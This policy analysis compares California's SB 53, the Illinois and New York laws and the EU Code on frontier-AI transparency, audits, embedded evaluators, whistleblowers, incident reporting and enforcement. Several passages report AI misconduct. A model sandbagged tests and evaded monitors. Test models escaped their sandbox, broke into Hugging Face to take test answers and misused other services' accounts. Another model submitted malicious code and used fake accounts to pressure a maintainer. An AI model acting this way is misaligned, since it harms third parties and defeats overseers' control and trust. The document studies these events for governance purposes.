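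OpenAI's reply concerns releases, so it would not reduce the risk from a model that staff already use. Anthropic's reply addresses internal use directly, but outsiders still depend on what the company chooses to tell them. Even members of Congress have had trouble getting answers. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Casar's House office wrote that the company had not fully explained some matters, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach.

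If companies start reserving their best models for themselves, SB 53's public reports will cover only the weaker ones. California could close much of this gap by building on the act's requirement that frameworks cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally". A company that makes this decision could also have to publish a short notice saying that the model exists, what staff use it for and whether the company has assessed its risks, and send the details to the state. The legislature would first have to define "extensively", which the act does not. It could set a monthly threshold for the number of tokens a model generates for staff and internal agents, which developers can readily count.

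## Publishing results and having outsiders check them

California's SB 53 requires developers to explain the risks of a released model in a report published on their websites. Under the EU Code, developers send the detailed report to the AI Office, and the public may get only a summary.

### Public reports and confidential ones

In California, every frontier developer's transparency report must give basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and general restrictions. Under the text in AGORA, a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card can serve as the report if it covers all of this. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, under which companies make similar disclosures directly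 to regulators.

The act does not define "summaries", so a company could probably comply with a few paragraphs. The company may also redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. Trade secrets are the broadest ground, because almost any detail of how a company trains or tests its models might help a competitor. The company has to explain its redactions, but the act does not assign anyone to routinely compare the redacted version with the original.

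The Code's equivalent is the Model Report, which contains the company's full case for releasing the model.

| | SB 53 transparency report | Model Report under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Main reader | The public | The AI Office |
| Test results | Summaries | Detailed results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| Outside evaluators | How far they took part | Their reports, where available |
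| Permitted redactions | The five grounds above, with an explanation | None, unless national security law requires them |
| Public version | The report itself | A summary, if the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risk |

The random samples let the AI Office judge whether a model failed a task or merely refused it. Readers of California's public reports have to rely on the company's account of this. But the AI Office has limited staff, while any researcher, journalist or competitor can look for gaps in a public report.

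Companies disclosed rather little before SB 53 took effect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored developers out of 100 on what they reveal about their models and business practices. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, training computation, and how people use their models after release.

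Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. SB 53 is unlikely to raise the scores much. It doesn't require companies to publish anything about training data and requires very little about how people use their models, so a developer could comply fully with the act and still score badly.

### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

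Public reports let outsiders compare what a company promised with what it published. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes one such comparison. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law, SB 53, at least three times that year. The group alleged that OpenAI had failed to publish a required assessment of the risk that its models would escape human control.

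The complaint depends on the wording of the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's official framework under the act. In it, OpenAI defines three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. OpenAI states that it estimates the severity and probability of harm in all three areas and reviews the tiers when deciding whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. It also states that it documents the results in its transparency reports and publishes details in system cards or other reports when a model launches.

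OpenAI published the framework in May and released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, none of the system cards mentions the tiers or has a section for any of the framework's risk categories. OpenAI instead rated the models under its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

This makes little practical difference for cyberattacks, because Astra's Critical rating corresponds to Tier 3. Loss of control is a harder case because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment for it.

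The Astra system card reports that, when instructed to, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Under the governance framework, a Tier 2 model can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods". It is a matter of judgement whether Astra does so "reliably", and OpenAI would have shown its judgement by assigning a tier.

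OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the governance framework explained how its practices align with specific regulatory requirements. OpenAI thus gave a reason for having two documents, but not for leaving the tiers out of the system cards.

The claim that OpenAI had to publish a tier for every model is fairly weak. In its framework, OpenAI says it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and never expressly promises to publish a tier for each model.

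The claim about the missing assessment is stronger. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it conducts under its framework, and a model's escape from human control counts as a catastrophic risk if it could cause enough harm. If OpenAI assessed this risk for Astra, it had to publish a summary of the assessment and its results. If it did not assess the risk, it seems to have departed from its own framework. OpenAI's best defence is probably that the system card's alignment and monitoring sections are the summary, under different headings. A short table linking each part of the card to the framework would have prevented most of the dispute.

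The two sides had a similar argument in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that the model's High rating for cybersecurity should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under the Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that it believed this model did not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

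Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. SB 53 contains no such rule for safety frameworks, so a company may benefit from writing an ambiguous one.

The Midas Project could see that the tiers were missing, but it had no way to find out whether OpenAI had assigned them internally. An auditor with access to internal records could have settled this quickly. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation had criticised the act for providing no systematic way to verify compliance. It expected enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

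### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, whether the framework is adequate, and whether the safeguards work. These checks need different evidence and can have different results.

Suppose a company promises that outside testers will attack its filters before each release, and that no more than 5% of the testers' harmful requests will get through.

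| Question | In this example | Evidence | Who must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company follow its framework? | Did the tests take place before release, and was the result 5% or lower? | Contracts, dates, test logs | An independent auditor in Illinois, from 2028 |
| Is the framework adequate? | Is 5% low enough for this model? | The safety case, estimates of the threat | The company itself under the Code, with review by the AI Office; no auditor under the state laws |
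| Do the safeguards work? | Would real criminals do better than the testers? | New attacks on the complete service, records of misuse | The company under the Code, in most cases with independent evaluators; no auditor under the state laws |

A company that promised a limit of 50% and achieved 40% would pass the compliance check with dangerously weak filters. A company can also miss its own deadline without making anyone noticeably less safe, as Anthropic did when it finished a round of tests three days late in 2024. A favourable compliance audit could therefore mislead readers who take it as a finding that the models are safe.

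Even a compliance check has limits, because auditors usually examine a sample of records. Suppose staff approve access to model weights 10,000 times a year, and 1% of the approvals lack the required second signature. An auditor who checks 60 randomly chosen records has only a 45% chance of finding a violation:

1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 0.45

With 300 records, the chance rises to 95%. An audit report should therefore state how many records the auditor checked and how many violations the auditor found.

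### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois is the only state that requires independent audits of frontier developers. Large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers run a trial audit before the requirement applies to them.

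The auditor must be independent and have suitable experience, including technical expertise in frontier model safety. According to DLA Piper, the law gives auditors access to all the materials they need, provided they follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. This access should let an auditor see, for example, whether a company assigned its models to tiers without publishing the result.

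The two law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. DLA Piper says it covers only the part of the act on safety frameworks, while Levi and colleagues say it covers the developer's obligations under the act. DLA Piper's description is closer to the statute's wording. If that description is right, the audit may not cover some duties outside that part, such as incident reporting.

The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has put senior people in charge of the framework and given them enough power. This could be the most valuable part of the audit, because checking for missed deadlines would not reveal whether the company ignores its risk officer.

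The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. It makes the redactions itself, on the same grounds as in California, and must explain them. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version, and DLA Piper found no provision giving any state body an explicit right to the full text. This is strange for an audit law, because the officials who enforce it may know no more about a violation than the public does. The developer does have to keep the full report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

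*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit "relatively modest" because it checks whether companies follow their own frameworks, not whether their safeguards are adequate. It also warns that nobody can meaningfully audit a vague promise. For example, OpenAI's governance framework says only that the company "may" seek advice from outside experts, so an auditor would find it compliant even if it consulted none.

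Industry groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the requirement as premature, since there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. The NYU centre replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will encourage them to develop the missing methods. This reply is persuasive for compliance audits, which resemble work auditors already do in other industries, but it would be less so for a law that required auditors to certify that models were safe. New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement in the original RAISE Act, but the state dropped it after months of negotiation.

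A shortage of qualified auditors is a practical problem for both kinds of audit. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Their Carnegie report also shows how small the field is. Of its contributors and advisers, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's Office of Emergency Services. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason to judge it leniently, so independence rules should cover future jobs as well as shareholdings and fees.

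### Licensed verifiers in the federal draft

According to DLA Piper, the Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft from June 2026, would instead have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations". Large frontier developers would have to hire these organizations to perform audits. Virginia has passed a law directing state officials to study whether a similar system would work there.

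Licensing partly answers the objection that no certified auditors exist, because the government would decide who qualifies. The government could also withdraw the licence of a firm that approved everything. Illinois requires the auditor to be competent but does not license auditors.

Neither approach removes the main conflict of interest, which is that the developer hires the auditor. A strict auditor might lose the contract to a more lenient one, even if both have licences. A regulator could avoid this by assigning auditors to developers and charging the developers for the work. Illinois already charges large developers for the cost of administering its act, so this would not require an entirely new way of raising money.

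OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules the same week. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the blueprint would write recent and pending state laws, including Illinois's, into federal law.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An annual audit reviews what a company has already done, while an evaluator working inside the company can examine a model during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough, because some of the worst risks may arise during internal use and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. For example, the intrusion into Hugging Face happened well before release, so tests of the final model could not have prevented it.

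Pressure for closer scrutiny grew after that incident. On 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of its agents' misbehaviour. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Altman promised three days later to match Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same level of access as employees.

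Anthropic's arrangement began first. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. The six evaluators have company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, though both have less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

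OpenAI's agreements came a month later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The protocols cover matters such as settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

| Evaluator and host | Work inside the company | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access, assessing risks | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
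| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, looking for attempts by models to undermine their controls | Public reports, with the right to explain the limits of the work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Findings for both the company and the public |

All four of OpenAI's assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the areas its team will examine, including whether training itself rewards models for undermining their controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets the narrower task of finding out how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. This still matters because OpenAI relies on those tests to decide whether a model is fit to release.

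NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. The scope of access matters because evaluators with broad access can follow an unexpected lead from a test result to the training data or the company's internal messages. Evaluators with a fixed task have to ask for wider access first, which shows the company what they suspect.

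### What evaluators can tell the public

METR's first results from Anthropic show the value and limits of this access. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders could not have reached this conclusion from public documents alone, and Anthropic let METR publish it.

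METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that they cannot see and that other experts might interpret differently.

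METR had guarded against this problem by negotiating the right to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work at OpenAI.

Readers learn more from these rights than from the redaction rules in SB 53 and the Illinois act. Under both laws, the developer describes what kind of information it removed but need not disclose whether the conclusion depended on it. Illinois could easily improve its audits by letting each auditor state publicly whether the redactions hide anything important to the findings.

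Both companies' arrangements are voluntary, like the White House commitments from September. The state laws do not require a developer to let evaluators work inside the company, so a company that disliked its evaluators' findings could decline to invite them back.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees often know about a problem long before an auditor does. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts or policies to stop them from reporting. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and update the person who made the report every month. They must also share the reports with directors and officers every quarter, withholding any report from a director or officer accused in it.

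The act gives these employees an advantage in court. An employee must show that a protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons.

However, the protection covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who discovers that a model can help build a weapon may not qualify, and neither may a contractor doing safety tests. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

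California's general whistleblower law partly fills this gap by protecting other employees who report violations of law, including violations of SB 53. It helps less when the danger is serious but the company has broken no rule, which could happen quite often because SB 53 lets companies write most of their own rules.

The act also limits who can receive a protected report. Permitted recipients include the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate, but not journalists or outside evaluators. Illinois adopted whistleblower protections like California's, while New York's act has none, according to DLA Piper.

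### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

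The researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company can enforce a rule against sharing certain information for honest reasons, or use it against employees whose opinions it dislikes. To judge this case, the public would need to know what information the researchers shared, whether they had permission, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases.

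SB 53 might not protect them even if Korbak's account is correct. All three may well count as covered employees because they are safety researchers, but the act does not protect disclosures to METR. They would have a stronger claim if they had also raised a qualifying danger with a superior and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. General employment law might still protect them.

Five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI signed its agreement with METR for embedded assessments. The protocols include a section on discussions with employees, which matter because evaluators often need staff to point them to the right records. Employees will speak less frankly if they fear being fired for a mistake about what they may share. California could reduce that fear by protecting good-faith disclosures to evaluators the company has invited in.

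## Reporting safety incidents

The three state laws and the EU Code all require developers to report incidents to the authorities, sometimes within days, but they differ on which events count. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI called the event unprecedented, but California's SB 53 did not require the company to report it.

### Definitions and deadlines

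SB 53, in AGORA's copy, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- **Weights:** unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** harm resulting from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- **Loss of control:** loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

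The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act repeats these definitions almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine describes Illinois's core requirements as substantially the same. The EU Code instead sets a separate deadline for each type of harm.

| Framework | Event | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
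| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief |
| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the danger |
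| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |

The start of the reporting period can matter as much as its length. If a company strongly suspects an incident but is still investigating, the period has probably begun in New York and Illinois, but in California the company could argue that it has not yet "discovered" anything.

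SB 53's 24-hour rule helps mostly to prevent further harm, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four definitions of such an incident require harm that has already happened. If criminals stole a model's weights and seemed about to use them in an attack, the law would not require the developer to warn the police until someone was hurt, unless the theft also involved a model deceiving its developer.

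The reports also differ in content. California's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident arose from internal use. Under Commitment 9 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the first report must also describe the victims, the chain of events and the company's response. The signatory then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submits a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving it. In California and New York, a developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to.

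### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 16 July, the model-hosting platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

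OpenAI (2026) was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. For this test, it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left off the filters that protect the public version. The models got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain solutions to the test. OpenAI says they were "hyperfocused" on the test and went to extreme lengths for a narrow goal.

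Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, but the models had already taken test solutions from its production database. The models had also used an account on each of four other services without permission. The published reports describe no deaths or injuries. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings.

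Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The act's text supports that conclusion, though more clearly for some definitions than for others.

The definition involving model weights does not apply, because the models were looking for test answers. Even if they had taken a frontier model's weights, the act would cover the incident only if someone had also been injured.

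The incident matches SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in type but not in scale. The act's list of conduct includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control, and both happened here. However, a catastrophic risk must also involve more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A prosecutor could argue that such a risk had begun to materialise once the models were attacking real companies, and that any resulting harm counts. The more natural reading is that the harm itself must reach that scale.

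"Loss of control" is the plainest description of what happened, because OpenAI did not want its models on the internet or inside Hugging Face. But the definition of loss of control also requires death or bodily injury.

The deception definition is the only one that could apply without physical harm or a billion-dollar loss, and it raises three questions. One is whether the models used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI. They got past its controls by exploiting a software flaw, which is closer to breaking in than to lying. If they used stolen credentials at Hugging Face, they deceived Hugging Face, but the act covers only deception of the developer.

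It is also unclear whether the exclusion for evaluations applies. The incident took place during an evaluation, but the act excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking within a closed environment, not to see whether the models would subvert OpenAI's own controls, which weakens its case for the exclusion. OpenAI could answer that anyone who asks a model to find and exploit weaknesses should expect it to do so in the test environment too.

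The event probably showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the models had moved from a sealed test to a real company's systems without human help. The best argument against a duty to report is therefore that there was no clear deception. This is a strange basis for the decision, since a model that openly breaks through its developer's controls can be just as dangerous as one that tricks its way past them.

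### The same intrusion under the other frameworks

New York's act would give the same answer as California's, only with a shorter deadline for incidents that qualify. Illinois's probably would too.

The Code, by contrast, probably did require a report. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks", with no minimum number of casualties. It also defines a model to include versions with few or no safeguards, so OpenAI did not take GPT-5.6 Sol outside the Code by removing its filters for the test. It is less clear whether the unreleased prototype was covered, because the EU's duties apply to models that a provider places on the market. Sol's involvement should be enough to require a report, assuming OpenAI was already offering that model in the EU.

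OpenAI publicly identified its models on 21 July. Even if it had learned of their role only that day, its first report would have been due by 26 July. These reports are confidential, so the lack of a public report does not show that OpenAI failed to file. The European Commission could not yet enforce the rules.

OpenAI would have one good argument against a duty to report. Under the Code's glossary, the AI Act's definitions prevail over the Code's own wording, and the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches separately. It covers incidents that result in death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A breach might still qualify if it exposed personal data or seriously damaged property, but the AI Office should say whether a breach is reportable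 when it does neither.

### The UK test incident

In the same month, AISI had its own incident while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI described the incident in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) and said no harm resulted.

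AISI then replayed the scenario and found that the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, though, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment.

SB 53 would probably not have required a report of this incident. Anthropic would have been responsible for any report to California, because the law covers incidents "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, whoever is running them. No one was hurt, which rules out the definitions involving model weights and loss of control, and there was no catastrophic harm. The deception was real this time, but the model directed it at the project's maintainer, not at Anthropic.

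Under the Code, the attack was probably a near miss, which the glossary defines as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". The Code does not require a separate report of a near miss, and neither did British law.

### Logs, detection and attribution

A reporting deadline helps only after someone has noticed the incident and traced it to a particular model. Suppose a developer takes 90 days to notice an intrusion and then uses California's full 15 days to report it. The state learns of it after 105 days. New York's 72-hour deadline would reduce this to 93 days, only 11% less. If the developer instead noticed the intrusion in half the time, California would learn of it after 60 days, even with the longer deadline.

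Developers can be slow to detect incidents. Anthropic did not know about its models' three break-ins until after OpenAI's disclosure, so no reporting deadline could have made it report them sooner.

Attribution, or working out whose model was responsible, usually requires records from both the victim and the developer. The victim needs a log of what the intruder did and when. The developer needs a log of its systems' outgoing connections and the transcript showing which version of which model made them. Investigators can then match the times and destinations. In the Hugging Face case, both companies had noticed unusual activity on their own systems, but each had only part of the evidence until they compared findings.

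If either log is missing, the match may be impossible. A developer that deletes its connection logs after 30 days cannot check a complaint about something that happened 45 days ago. When an attacker runs a downloaded model on a private computer, the developer has no logs.

The Code partly deals with this. One of its recitals warns that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident, and concludes that companies must start tracking it beforehand. Signatories must keep what they collect for at least five years. They must also look for incidents in police reports, news coverage and research papers, and tell customers how to report problems. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they identify incidents and follow that description, but it doesn't specify which logs to keep or for how long.

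California and New York let members of the public report incidents. Hugging Face could have reported an attack by an unidentified AI agent to the state this way. However, the form includes a question about why the incident qualifies, which a victim may not be able to answer without the developer's records. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

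Early reports are also likely to contain mistakes. A week after Hugging Face's disclosure, neither company had given the exact date of the attack, according to Fortune (2026), although the date is the first item on California's form. Hugging Face later amended its account to clarify that the attackers had not compromised Modal, a company whose platform hosted code involved in the attack (Fortune, 2026). It also corrected how long the attack had lasted (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). These corrections are a good reason to require updates, as the Code does, but not to delay the first report, because officials can act on a rough account if they know it is rough.

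### What near-miss reports would add

Aviation authorities count near-accidents as serious incidents. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand's *Part 12* rules define a serious incident as one "involving circumstances indicating that an accident nearly occurred". Investigators can learn almost as much from a near collision between two airliners as from a crash.

OpenAI had warnings of this kind before the Hugging Face intrusion. According to its technical report on the incident (OpenAI), agents used a piece of internal software in unexpected ways in May to communicate with one another. In early July, agents compromised the same software and caused an outage. Neither event seems to meet any of SB 53's definitions without evidence that the agents had deceived OpenAI.

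A near-miss rule could have required a report on at least the July outage, since agents under test had attacked software that helped contain them. The intrusion followed within weeks, so a report might have come too late to prevent it. But a prompt warning could have led other developers to check their own test environments, as OpenAI's eventual disclosure led Anthropic to do.

Near misses also reveal trends sooner because there are more of them. Suppose the industry has 200 near misses a year, about 17 a month, and one serious incident for every hundred near misses. If the danger doubled, a typical month would bring about 33 near misses, which would almost never happen by chance at the old rate. Serious incidents would rise from two a year to four. But at the old rate, chance alone would produce four or more in about one year in seven, so regulators who counted only serious incidents could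 not be sure that anything had changed.

It is hard to decide which events developers should have to report. Anthropic's internal supervisor flagged about 10,000 cases a week, most of them presumably harmless, and no agency could investigate that many. A workable rule might cover only events in which a model crossed a boundary set by its developer, such as reaching the internet from a sealed test or using an account without permission. Developers could report attempts that the controls blocked as a monthly total. This rule would still give developers some reason to set fewer boundaries, so regulators would also need to check that test environments had proper ones.

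Companies also need to feel safe reporting their own mistakes. In US aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system, and the regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that a pilot reports promptly. The Code offers only partial reassurance, in a recital stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, which spares companies some embarrassment but does not protect them from penalties. A near-miss rule could bar the state from using a prompt and honest report as evidence against the company, while still allowing penalties for hiding an event.

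SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, came closer to a near-miss rule. It would have required reports within 72 hours of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm occurred. These included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the original draft. On incident reporting, the events of July support Wiener, though OpenAI could still have disputed whether the intrusion increased the risk of critical harm.

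### OpenAI's proposed amendments

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI was the first major developer to request changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models cannot bypass a company's internal controls.

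OpenAI would define those incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" is the most valuable part, because reporting would not have to wait for an injury or a billion-dollar loss. The Hugging Face intrusion would clearly qualify. The AISI incident might, depending on what the malicious code could do.

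Other parts of the definition are too narrow. It excludes cases where a model breaks only its own developer's controls, so it would still not cover the May and early July episodes at OpenAI. It also excludes cases where a model deletes a hospital's records without reading them, since this destroys confidential information but does not necessarily expose it. Near misses involving weapons do not qualify either.

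Extending the law to models in training would change less than it seems, because SB 53 and its incident form already cover internal use. The act does miss models that have not yet used 10^26 operations, since it defines a frontier model by the computation already used to train it. In July, however, the bigger obstacle was the kind of harm the act requires. The legislature would also have to require developers to report the incidents their monitoring detects. Otherwise, a developer could detect an incident, record it properly and still not have to tell the state.

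OpenAI's request has drawn suspicion because large companies can often afford to follow rules that smaller competitors cannot. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and required substantial computing power. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, pointed out that competitors may not be able to absorb such costs. Supporting a stricter law could also improve OpenAI's reputation with regulators and investors after the hack.

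The suspicion is reasonable, but it mostly concerns whom the new duties should cover. SB 53 already requires every frontier developer to report incidents, whatever its revenue. Reporting an incident costs little, while continuous monitoring of training and tests can cost a great deal. California could limit the monitoring duty to developers with revenues above $500 million, but a small company's model can break into a hospital's computer systems as easily as a large company's. It would be better to require monitoring only when a developer tests a model's hacking abilities with its safeguards off. A small company could then avoid the cost by not running such tests, or by having them run at an outside laboratory that already has the necessary controls.

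Whatever OpenAI's motives, its proposal responds to a real weakness in the law. Under the current definitions, California could receive no reports in a year when several companies' models broke into real systems. Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents like these to become more frequent and more consequential, and they conclude that the state must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

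## Enforcing the rules

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two laws much older than SB 53. SB 53 provides only fines for breaches of a developer's duties, and they are too small to matter much to a large developer. The European Commission has much stronger powers under the AI Act, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026.

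### The EU's powers in the order of a case

Suppose the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, suspects that a provider's filters are much weaker than the provider claimed in its safety case. The office can start with an informal discussion, known in the act as a structured dialogue, and can then formally request documents, such as the results of the provider's own attacks on the filters. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incomplete or misleading answers.

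If the documents do not settle the matter, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

The Commission can then require the provider to meet its duties under the act, or to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The provider may offer commitments instead, such as closing known jailbreaks within three days, and the Commission can make these binding.

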